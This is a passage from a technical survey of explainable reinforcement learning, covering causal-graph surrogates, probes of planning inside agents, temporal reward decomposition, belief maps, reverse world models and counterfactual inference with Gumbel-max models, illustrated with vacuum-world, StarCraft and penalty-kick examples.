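Some agents do consult a model before each action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) gives the example of MuZero, which searches through possible futures in a learned model and picks the action with the best long-run consequences. In such an agent, the model's predictions are among the causes of the action.

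The vacuum world shows the difference. The machine is on square 1, which is clean, and square 2 is dirty. A planning agent would simulate all three actions, predict returns of 19 for Right and 18.1 for each of the other two, and go right. Suppose someone then edits its model so that sucking no longer cleans square 2. All three predicted returns fall to 10, and the agent has no reason to move. The one-line policy would still go right, whatever the model predicted.

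After the edit, "there is nothing to gain by going right" would correctly explain why the planning agent stays, even though it would be false about the floor. So an explanation can accurately describe the agent's computation because it repeats the agent's mistake about the environment.

An agent can plan with a model that people can't read. MuZero's model, for example, uses hidden vectors rather than named variables. An explanation that gives a single causal chain would also leave out part of the computation, because the agent chose its action by comparing several possible futures. But if an agent planned with a causal model like the one Yu and colleagues built, its explanations would be much more likely to describe its reasons.

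### CausalXRL as a model of behaviour

Zhang and colleagues claim less for CausalXRL. They describe its graphs as *surrogate models*, simpler models fitted afterwards to imitate an agent's behaviour, and say that the graphs do not recover the agent's internal reasoning.

Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and try to destroy each other. The raw state has 27 numbers for each square of a 16 × 16 map, or 6,912 in all. CausalXRL replaces these with the unit counts that the experts chose. For every ordered pair of these features, A and B, the program then decides whether to draw an arrow from A to B:

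1. It trains a model to predict the next change in B from A and all the other features. The model is a sum of many small regression trees, a method called BART.
2. For each recorded state, it makes one prediction with A at its average value and another with A one standard deviation higher, leaving the other features unchanged. The difference is the estimated effect of A on B.
3. It draws the arrow if at least 97.5% of these estimates have the same sign.

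The result is a *global graph* of the recorded games. To explain a particular moment, the program reuses the trained models to estimate the effects in that state alone. The resulting *local graph* also shows the size and direction of each effect.

Some arrows mainly reflect the rules of the game. For example, more barracks lead to more light units because barracks produce them. Other arrows depend on the agent's habits. In one local graph, more heavy units lead to fewer ranged units, and vice versa. No rule makes a heavy unit prevent a ranged one, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the two arrows as a trade-off in what the agent chooses to produce. The graph for an agent with different priorities might not have these arrows.

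The published global graph also contains this pair of arrows and a third from the opponent's barracks to the agent's workers. The third probably reflects how the agent responds to its opponent. All three disappear when Zhang and colleagues judge effects with a 99% interval instead of a 95% one. These arrows are more informative about the agent than most of the others, but they are also the least certain.

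Zhang and colleagues assume that the features include every confounder, but unit counts leave out where the units are and how healthy they are. If a raid near the base kills workers and also prompts the agent to build ranged units, the graph could wrongly show that building ranged units reduces the number of workers. Zhang and colleagues added the time step as a feature to avoid false arrows between things that only happen at the same stage of a game.

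To test whether the graphs capture behaviour, they added the agent's actions as variables and predicted each action from its parents in the local graph. They compared the results with those of a linear model and a decision tree that received the state features directly. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions. It also compares the time needed to find a global graph with the times for PC and FCI, two standard search algorithms that use conditional independence tests.

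| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | PC, time | FCI, time | CausalXRL, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

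CausalXRL beat the decision tree in every environment except Cart Pole, with its largest lead in MicroRTS-Lite. But the causal graph may not be the reason. BART combines many trees, which often predicts better than using one. Each of CausalXRL's predictors also received features that the graph did not identify as causes. A fairer comparison would have included BART with all the features and no graph.

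Zhang and colleagues also restricted the test to cases in which the action had at least one parent in the graph, so the scores don't cover actions for which the graph offered no explanation. The MicroRTS graphs they present as explanations contain only unit counts, with no variables for actions, so the test supports those graphs only indirectly.

CausalXRL has a clearer advantage in speed. It ran between 8 and 46 times faster than the older algorithms, although Zhang and colleagues did not compare how many true arrows each one found. Eight strategy-game experts tried the graphs and mostly rated them well, but good ratings don't show that an explanation is true of the agent.

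Even perfect accuracy would show only that CausalXRL was faithful to the agent's behaviour, not to its computation.

### Testing a story about an agent

Claims about what an agent has learned need their own tests, but researchers who used saliency maps rarely ran them. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental evidence.

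Atrey and colleagues tested three such stories by changing the state of a game and checking whether the saliency map changed as each story implied. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A popular story is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, the highlighting weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right.

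In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. To test whether the agent used the score to find its way around, the researchers froze it, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. The agent was evidently sensitive to the score, but the maps could not show how the agent used it. The third hypothesis was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, but moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how strongly the maps highlighted them.

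A causal chain can be tested in a similar way. In Build-Marine, one could start the game with far more supply depots than the agent needs for barracks and marines. If the agent still built more, the stated reason for building them would be wrong or at least incomplete, even if every arrow in the chain correctly described the game.

### World models recovered from an agent's choices

An agent without a separate world model may still have learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents must have learned this if they can achieve a wide enough range of goals. Their theorem concerns *goal-conditioned* agents, which receive a goal as an extra input, and shows how to recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

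Imagine a vacuum world in which dirt keeps coming back and sucking works nine times out of ten. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can go left first and then succeed in at most k of its next 100 attempts to clean, or go right first and succeed in more than k. The agent can't change how often sucking works, so it should choose the more likely outcome, and its first move shows which one it chose. A competent agent goes right when k is small and left when k is large. It switches at about k = 90, so the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.9.

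The theorem limits the error of such estimates. Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals that a goal can put in sequence, and δ the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.9 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.042 if the agent is optimal, and at most 0.06 if it succeeds half as often as an optimal one. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

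The result does not extend to every successful agent. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent only has to reach goals immediately after its first action, nothing about the transition probabilities can be learned from its policy. The agents in Build-Marine and Lunar Lander have longer tasks, but each has a single reward function and takes no goals as input. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that a policy optimal for a single reward does not contain full information about the environment. For instance, the one-line vacuum policy is the same whether sucking works 90% of the time or 50%.

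Agents that do take many goals may be good at some and poor at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that a broad class of non-optimal agents cannot keep their failure rate below a fixed limit as goals become arbitrarily long. They therefore check one transition at a time. If an agent performs well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, that transition's probability can be estimated from the agent's choices with a small error. For transitions that fail the check, a model built from the agent's behaviour must differ noticeably from the real environment. Their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it is useful for checking what an agent knows, not for discovering how an unfamiliar environment works.

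Recovering a model from a policy also doesn't show that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which recovers a causal model from an agent that copes with many changes to its environment. That theorem doesn't establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

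The agent may need little reasoning to satisfy the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. In that proof, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. It must work out which outcome is more likely, but it doesn't need to plan a route.

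Yu and colleagues' claim could be tested with a variant of the theorem. The standard version recovers the true environment because the agent is assumed to do well in it. If the agent instead does well by the standards of its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. One could train a goal-conditioned agent in a causal model that wrongly shows workers earning nothing, then check whether the model recovered from its choices contains the same mistake. A match would show that the policy encodes the model's content, but not that it reasons along the model's causal chains.

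### A plan inside a model-free agent

To find out how an agent reasons, researchers have to look inside its network. Bush and colleagues did this with a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps. The agent's memory holds a separate group of numbers for each square of the board, and the network runs three rounds of computation before every move.

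Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would include two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, to predict both facts. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the visible board, which suggests that the network had computed this information.

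Over the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent appeared to plan a short route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate as it kept computing.

A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the agent's plans. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' weights to the network's activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never use and to point the agent towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after these changes and after random changes of similar size.

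| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random change | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between changes. But the probe weights worked better in every layer, and in the third layer they redirected the boxes about 20 times as often as random changes did. This is strong evidence that the decoded plan helps cause the agent's moves, so an explanation such as "it is going around the wall to push this box left" can be faithful to the agent's computation.

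The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of selected examples. The probes also recover only what the agent expects to do and where the boxes will go as a result, not a general world model that predicts the effect of any action. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a few other networks and in a version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

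A similar experiment could show whether a causal chain describes the Build-Marine policy. Researchers could look in the policy network for a signal that predicts the agent will soon build barracks, then suppress that signal. If the agent stopped building supply depots, the link from depots to barracks would be part of the agent's computation as well as a rule of the game.

### Language models as agents

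Researchers have begun to apply causal methods to language models that act as agents. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a recorded run as a structural causal model. It changes one step, such as an action or an observation, and reruns the real agent from that point many times, because the agent's choices are partly random. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) also uses the language model itself as the equation for the agent's actions, so only the environment needs a separate model. These methods avoid the errors of a surrogate model of the agent, but rerunning an agent shows how it behaves without explaining how it computes its choices.

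Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can also test whether that reasoning affects what the agent does. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of the written reasoning with a contradictory one and lets the agent continue. If the answer stays the same, the original step probably didn't determine it.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues combined tests of this kind with probes. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a grid world where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in the model's written reasoning, they forced it to choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled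 first, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. The model may therefore make a decision long before it writes the sentence announcing it.

Probes could often recover facts about the grid from the model's internal activity, but its moves did not always reflect those facts. In three examples, its output correctly stated that a wall blocked the chosen direction, yet it moved that way anyway. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning text from one decision to another, the model's choice usually followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. By contrast, Bush and colleagues could redirect the Sokoban agent's moves by editing the plan their probes had found.

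## Which methods explain consequences many steps ahead?

The Build-Marine chain from supply depots to marines took four steps. An agent in a video game may act hundreds of times before a decision leads to a reward, and a causal chain that long is hard to get right and to read. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to skip most of the links, or to predict distant outcomes without simulating every step in between.

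### Why long chains go wrong

When a program simulates the future, it feeds each prediction back into the model to make the next one, so an early error affects every later prediction. If each prediction in a chain of n is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that each link is right | 4 links | 40 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 97% | 76% |
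| 0.90 | 66% | 1.5% |

If errors were independent, each link in a 40-link chain would have to be right 99.7% of the time for the whole chain to be right 90% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent. A model that wrongly shows workers earning nothing repeats the mistake at every step, while an agent that balances a pole will correct for many small errors in the pole's simulated position. Accuracy can fall as fast as the table shows, but it doesn't have to.

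Even a perfect model has trouble when events are partly random, because each step can lead to several different states. If the most likely outcome of every step has a probability of 0.9, the most likely 40-step future happens only 1.5% of the time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to an earlier method by van der Waa and colleagues, which explained an action by its most likely future. Simulating many futures helps, but any sample includes only some of the possibilities. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) reports signs of the same problem in games, where its explanations of whole sequences of actions seemed to get worse as the number of choices at each step rose.

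### Naming the action that comes next

One remedy is to mention only one later action instead of the whole chain. Psychologists use the term *opportunity chain* for a sequence in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident.

Madumal and colleagues built this idea into *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* after asking 30 people to explain StarCraft II agents in their own words. References to time, mainly to the agent's future actions, were the third most common element in the 240 explanations, after the agent's actions and the features of its situation. One person wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers".

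The program combines three models. The hand-drawn causal graph supplies the chain from the action to the reward variables. A small decision tree, fitted to the agent's recorded choices, supplies reasons for choosing the action, and the program keeps only the reasons that also lie on the causal chain. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, uses the agent's recent states and actions to predict a later action, called the *distal action*. The program includes this action in its explanation only if it belongs to the causal chain.

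If the agent trains a marine and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks, the explanation is that the agent has too few army units, and that training a marine lets it attack, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings. The earlier method's explanation would have included the army units and the goal but not the attack.

However, the network can't be used to determine whether one action enables another. It learns which action usually comes next on the causal chain, even if that action was already possible. In StarCraft II, a player needs barracks to train marines, but the agent in this example already has ten army units and could presumably attack without training another. The published computer tests don't resolve this either, because they measure how well the decision tree predicts the agent's next action, not how well the network predicts the later one.

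### Listing the rewards step by step

An agent's estimate of its return is a single number, which doesn't show when the rewards will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces *temporal reward decomposition*, which splits this number into a list of expected rewards, one for each future step.

In their introductory example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two estimated returns are fairly close, but the lists behind them are quite different:

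| Route | This step | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers to go down only because the coins arrive sooner.

To produce such lists, Towers and colleagues give the agent's network N + 1 outputs for each action: one for each of the next N rewards, and one for the total of everything later. During training, the first output learns from the reward the agent receives. Each of the next outputs learns from the previous output's estimate for the following state. For instance, the estimate of the reward 40 steps away learns from the estimate of the reward 39 steps away, made one step later. If a full list would be too long, each output can cover several steps. For example, six outputs can cover 30 rewards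 in groups of five.

The program never simulates a future, so it never makes predictions from a state that it predicted wrongly. Errors can still accumulate, because a wrong estimate for a nearby reward passes back into the estimates for more distant ones. But the agent learns all its estimates in states that it actually visited.

Towers and colleagues added the lists to existing Atari agents by retraining them, with little effect on performance. With N = 25, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout (387 for the original), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Training was about 10% slower. The lists describe the retrained agent, which may not behave exactly like the original. That agent uses the lists to choose its actions. It adds up the list for each action and normally takes the action with the highest total, so any error in a list is an error in the agent's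 own estimates rather than one introduced by the explanation.

At one moment in Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two appeared as sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, while the third and fourth were spread over several steps. Because each reward in this setting is 0 or 1, the height of a peak is the agent's estimate of the probability of a reward at that step. In Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared the agent's predicted rewards for firing with those for doing nothing. Doing nothing delayed one predicted reward but made no difference after that, so the agent was only choosing when to collect that reward.

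The lists also improve on ordinary saliency maps, which cannot separate near goals from distant ones. In Breakout, a map for the next step's reward highlighted the ball, and a map for the reward 40 steps away put more weight on the bricks.

Ruggeri and colleagues developed a similar method that leaves the agent unchanged and works for outcomes other than rewards. A user chooses an outcome o, and a separate model learns to predict

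Oₕ(s, a) = the expected value of o after h steps, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy

If the outcome is an event, such as a crash, Oₕ is the probability that it happens at that step. A user could therefore compare the probability of a crash 5, 10 or 20 steps after each of two actions. When all outcomes lie between −1 and 1, a list of H steps leaves out at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) of the discounted total. With γ = 0.9 and 40 steps, this limit is 0.15 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the value used for the Atari agents, it is 67 out of a possible 100, so 40 steps may cover less than half of the total. Towers and colleagues keep the remainder as a single total at the end of the list.

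If the recorded state is complete and the estimates are accurate, the difference between the lists for two actions is the causal effect of choosing one over the other. But neither method shows how the action produces that effect.

### Recording which states the agent expects

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, decompose the return by state instead of by time. For each state and action, their program keeps a *belief map*, which adds up how often the agent expects to be in every state and take every action from then on, with later visits counting for less. It updates the map alongside the Q-learning estimates and by nearly the same rule:

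H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1ₛₐ + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and 1ₛₐ is a map that is 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. s′ is the next state, and a′ is the best action there. Ordinary Q-learning has the reward in place of 1ₛₐ.

In the vacuum world, with the machine on a clean square 1 and square 2 dirty, the returns of 19 for Right and 18.1 for Suck break down as follows:

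| Later situation and action | Reward | Weight if it goes right now | Weight if it sucks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| On square 1, sucks needlessly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On square 1, goes right | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| On square 2, sucks up the dirt | 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Both squares clean, any action | 2 | 8.1 | 7.29 |

Multiplying each weight by its reward and adding the results gives 19 and 18.1 again. Yau and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree after every update if all the tables start at zero. The maps show that going right is better because it leads to a clean floor one step sooner.

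Yau and colleagues also prove that no one can recover such a map from the estimated returns after training. In their example, two routes both earn a reward of 2, so the estimated return is the same whichever route the agent expects to follow. One can still run the trained agent and watch what it does, but this may differ from what it learned to expect. One of their blackjack agents, trained on a small fixed set of games, stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did so because it overestimated its chance of going bust. Simulating real games would not have revealed this overestimate.

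Belief maps need a lot of memory. The vacuum world has 24 combinations of state and action, so a full set of maps needs 24 × 24 = 576 numbers. Taxi, a small test environment with 500 states and six actions, would need 9 million. A neural network can approximate the maps, but the guarantee of agreement is then lost. The maps also don't record the order of events, so in Taxi the outward and return journeys overlap. Yau and colleagues suggest replacing states with concepts that people use, so that a program could explain a chess move as leading to a pinned knight.

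### Comparing two simulated futures

If someone asks why an agent went down instead of up, one can simulate both choices and compare them. The difficulty is to pick out the differences that matter. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a separate model for each source of reward or penalty, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. The model for source c, called an *influence predictor*, learns from the agent's experience during training:

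U꜀(s, a) = |r꜀| + γ · max U꜀(s′, a′)

where r꜀ is the reward or penalty from that source alone and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The program simulates the agent's route and the route the user expected, averages each predictor along both, and puts the differences into a sentence. In the example, the agent goes down because the route up passes close to stairs, where it could fall. In more complex environments, the program looks only at the action and the next five steps.

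The formula takes a maximum, so the predictor gives the value for an agent that heads straight for the source, even if the source is a danger. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for falling, the value is 1 if the next action causes the fall, 0.9 if the fall is two actions away and 0.81 if it is three. The predictor therefore measures how close the stairs are, not how likely this agent is to fall down them. If the agent never stumbles and goes down only because that route is shorter, the program could still give the stairs as the reason.

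Alabdulkarim and colleagues consider the explanations highly faithful because the predictors are trained alongside the agent. But the agent doesn't use the predictors to choose its actions, and the Build-Marine agent doesn't use its world model for this either.

The method also needs a simulator or a world model, and a learned model again makes errors in long simulations. Editing a recorded run instead of simulating a new one may reduce these errors. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, found that world models that edit recorded runs were easier to learn when the environment was harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. They used the models to train agents, not to explain them. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that such counterfactuals also require reconstructing the hidden causes of what was observed.

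### Running the model backwards

Simulating the user's preferred action shows what would have followed, but not what would have made the agent choose it. To find that out, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues added a *reverse world model* to an agent from the Dreamer series (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, 2025). The reverse model trains on the agent's recorded experience in reverse order and learns to predict each state from the next state and the action between them.

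The user names the action they expected, which also implies a next state. The reverse model then generates an image of how the world should have looked beforehand. In a game where an agent had to gather ingredients and make coffee, Singh and colleagues moved, blocked or removed objects after training. The generated images showed the scene the agent needed to take the right action. A user who can't retrain an agent could instead use such an image to change the agent's surroundings.

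The model finds a state from which the action would lead to the desired result, but the agent might not choose that action there. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is on square 1, which is clean, and the user asks why it didn't suck. Sucking would leave square 1 clean whether it had been clean or dirty before. If the reverse model learned from records of the one-line policy, which sucks only on dirty squares, it correctly answers that the machine would have sucked if square 1 had been dirty. If it learned from random actions, it would give the wrong answer half the time. Records from early in training, when an agent acts differently, could cause the same error. A simple safeguard would be to give the generated state to the policy and check which action it picks.

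The image covers only one step, so distant consequences affect it only indirectly, through the policy the agent learned from them. Singh and colleagues also note that the reverse model depends on the agent's training, so it may work poorly in situations the agent rarely encountered.

### Replaying and summarising past behaviour

In 2024, Towers and colleagues introduced a method that shows users a past outcome instead of a prediction. It searches the agent's past observations for the one most similar to the present and plays a video of what followed. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with three other kinds of explanation, including the lists of expected rewards. People identified the agent's goal most often from the videos.

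The video shows events that happened in a past run, but using it to explain the present run assumes that this run will go the same way. That becomes less likely over time if the game is random or the match is poor. The program might also match two scenes because most of the screen is the same, even though they differ in the one detail that matters. The video also doesn't show which of the events after an action were caused by it.

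A graph can summarise thousands of runs, whereas a video covers only one. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) build such a graph by merging states that the agent treats alike and drawing arrows between the resulting groups. Their program starts with one group for each action the agent takes. It then repeatedly splits a group on the yes-or-no variable that makes the most difference to the expected return, and stops when no variable makes much difference. Finally, it counts how often the agent moves from each group to each of the others.

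Their test environment is a workshop where some items need others as parts. In a version with four items, item 1 is the goal and needs items 3 and 4, item 3 needs item 4, and making an item uses up its parts. There are eight unfinished states, but item 2 is irrelevant, so an ideal graph needs only four groups before the finish:

no useful parts → item 4 → item 3 → items 3 and 4 → finished

In larger versions, the number of states grew from 32 to more than a billion, while the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. Such a graph can stay readable even when an environment has too many states to list.

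The graph treats the next group as depending only on the current one. If half the states in a group lead to one place and half to another, the graph shows a 50% chance of each, even when the agent's route so far determines which one comes next. In tests with 32,768 states, the graphs predicted later actions correctly when the environment was deterministic, but when it was random they became steadily less accurate for actions further ahead. Grouping by return also has the weakness that Yau and colleagues identified, since two states can have the same return for different reasons.

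The arrows show what usually happens next under this policy. They aren't causal, and they may all change if the policy does. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) extends graphs of this kind with the goals an agent appears to pursue, on the grounds that people usually want explanations in terms of goals.

### One supply depot, three explanations

The Build-Marine agent from earlier had seven supply depots, one barracks and no marines, and chose to build more depots. Its simulated run is enough to sketch how three of the methods might explain that decision. The wording of each explanation is illustrative.

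| Style | Explanation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity chain | The agent builds depots to enable it to build barracks, because its goal is to produce marines. | When the marines will arrive, and how many |
| Rewards step by step | The expected rewards over the next four steps are 0, 0, 0 and 6. | How depots lead to marines |
| Reverse world model | The agent would have trained marines now if it had six barracks instead of one. | Why it builds depots first |

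The opportunity chain is the easiest to understand, but as noted earlier, the agent could already build barracks. A second list of rewards, for building barracks immediately, could show whether the extra depots mattered. If the agent would have produced the same six marines one step earlier, the depots were unnecessary. If it would have produced fewer, the depots were useful, though the lists alone could not show whether they helped by providing supplies or in some other way. A causal chain and a comparison of rewards would therefore work better together than alone.

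### Horizon, requirements and tests

The methods that explain consequences furthest ahead tend to show the least about how an action leads to them. The required inputs range from a hand-drawn graph to just a collection of recordings.

| Method | Horizon | Required knowledge | Causal content | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity chains | One later action, plus the goal | Hand-drawn causal graph, named variables, records of training | Causal chain in the environment; the enabling link is a prediction from past sequences | Next-action prediction by computer and by people |
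| Temporal reward decomposition | 40 steps in the Atari examples, plus a total for the rest | An agent that estimates returns, and retraining | Effect of an action on rewards, without the mechanism | Scores and estimates compared with the original agent; people identify its goal |
| Temporal policy decomposition | Any fixed number of steps | Outcomes chosen by the user, and experience of the environment | Effect of an action on those outcomes, without the mechanism | Accuracy of predictions by computer |
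| Belief maps | The whole future, but without its order | A small set of states, and access during training | Expected later states for each action | Agreement with estimated returns; examples |
| Experiential explanations | A whole simulated route, or the action and five more steps | Separate sources of reward, and a simulator or world model | Closeness of each source on two routes | People predict the agent's actions |
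| Reverse world model | One step back | An agent with a world model, and an action chosen by the user | A state that should lead to the other action | People find the cause of a failure |
| Video of a similar episode | The length of the clip | Recordings and a measure of similarity | None | People identify the agent's goal |
| Graph over groups of states | Many steps, with declining accuracy if events are random | Yes-or-no variables, estimated returns, recorded transitions | None; only how often one group follows another | Predicted actions compared with actual ones |

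## How can one tell what would have happened after a different action?

Several of these methods compare an action with an alternative by simulating both. A simulation can show what usually follows an action, but people often want to know about one particular occasion. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a driver who wonders whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking about the effect of an intervention. If the driver brakes hard and later wonders whether that prevented an accident, the question is counterfactual, and the answer depends on the chance events of that particular drive.

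### A new simulation or the same occasion

Suppose a football robot takes penalty kicks. It scores 60% of the time when it kicks left and 80% when it kicks right, and its records contain nothing else that affects the result. This time it kicked left and missed. A simulated kick to the right would score 80% of the time, but the chance that kicking right would have scored this time may be different, because the miss is evidence about the conditions. If a gust of wind caused the miss, it might also have spoiled a kick to the right.

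Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe the standard way to use such evidence, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It treats chance events as background variables, or *noise*, and has three steps:

1. Infer from what happened which values of the noise are likely.
2. Change the action and leave the other equations alone.
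3. Predict the outcome with the inferred noise.

A new simulation skips the first step, inferring the noise, and draws fresh noise instead. The "why not" answers of the earlier causal methods do the same. Madumal and colleagues treat the background variables as irrelevant once they have filled in the current state, and Yu and colleagues' equations have no separate noise term to infer.

If the environment has no randomness, the two approaches give the same result. Otherwise, a new simulation can make a good decision look bad. Yu and colleagues' program can compare the recorded result of the agent's action with the most likely simulated result of the alternative. Suppose the robot made the better choice, kicked right and missed. The recorded run ends without a goal, but the most likely result of a simulated kick to the left is a goal, so left wrongly looks like the better choice. Simulating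 both kicks would avoid this bias but would no longer explain what happened on this occasion.

### Why probabilities don't settle the answer

Even someone who knows both success rates exactly can't work out whether a kick to the right would have scored. The table describes three mechanisms that could decide the result. For each, it divides 100 penalties according to which of the two kicks would have scored.

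| What decides the result | Both score | Only left scores | Only right scores | Neither scores | Chance for right after a miss to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind: strong gusts spoil both kicks, weaker ones only the left | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20/40 = 0.5 |
| A separate random error for each kick | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 32/40 = 0.8 |
| A goalkeeper who sometimes dives to one side | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40/40 = 1 |

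All three mechanisms give the same success rates, 60% for left and 80% for right. The robot takes only one kick per penalty, so its records never show what both kicks would have done. More penalties would not help distinguish the mechanisms, but recording the wind or the goalkeeper's dive would.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give a formula for the full range of possible answers. Let f be the probability of what actually happened (0.4 for the miss), and q the usual probability of the outcome of interest under the other action (0.8 for a goal). If nothing is known about how the two actions share their noise, the counterfactual probability P can be anything in the range

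max(0, 1 − (1 − q)/f) ≤ P ≤ min(1, q/f)

For the penalty, this gives 0.5 to 1. When the actual outcome was nearly certain, f is close to 1 and both limits are close to q, so a new simulation is good enough. After a rare event, the range can be useless. If the chance of missing to the left had been only 5%, the formula would give 0 to 1. But these are the events people are likely to ask about. Nashed, Goldman and colleagues note in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) that researchers broadly agree that people often ask for explanations when an event doesn't fit their expectations.

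Uncertainty also accumulates over time. If all four steps of a plan had to succeed, each with a counterfactual probability between 0.5 and 1, the probability that the whole plan would succeed could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.

### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single number, one has to assume something about the noise. Oberst and Sontag assume that nature gives every possible outcome a score and that the outcome with the highest score happens. The score of outcome j is

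log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability of outcome j under the chosen action, and uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. The noise gⱼ follows a *Gumbel distribution*, which ensures that outcome j is selected with probability pⱼ. To find what would have happened after a different action, the program draws noise values that would have produced the actual outcome, replaces the probabilities with those of the other action, and selects an outcome again with the same noise.

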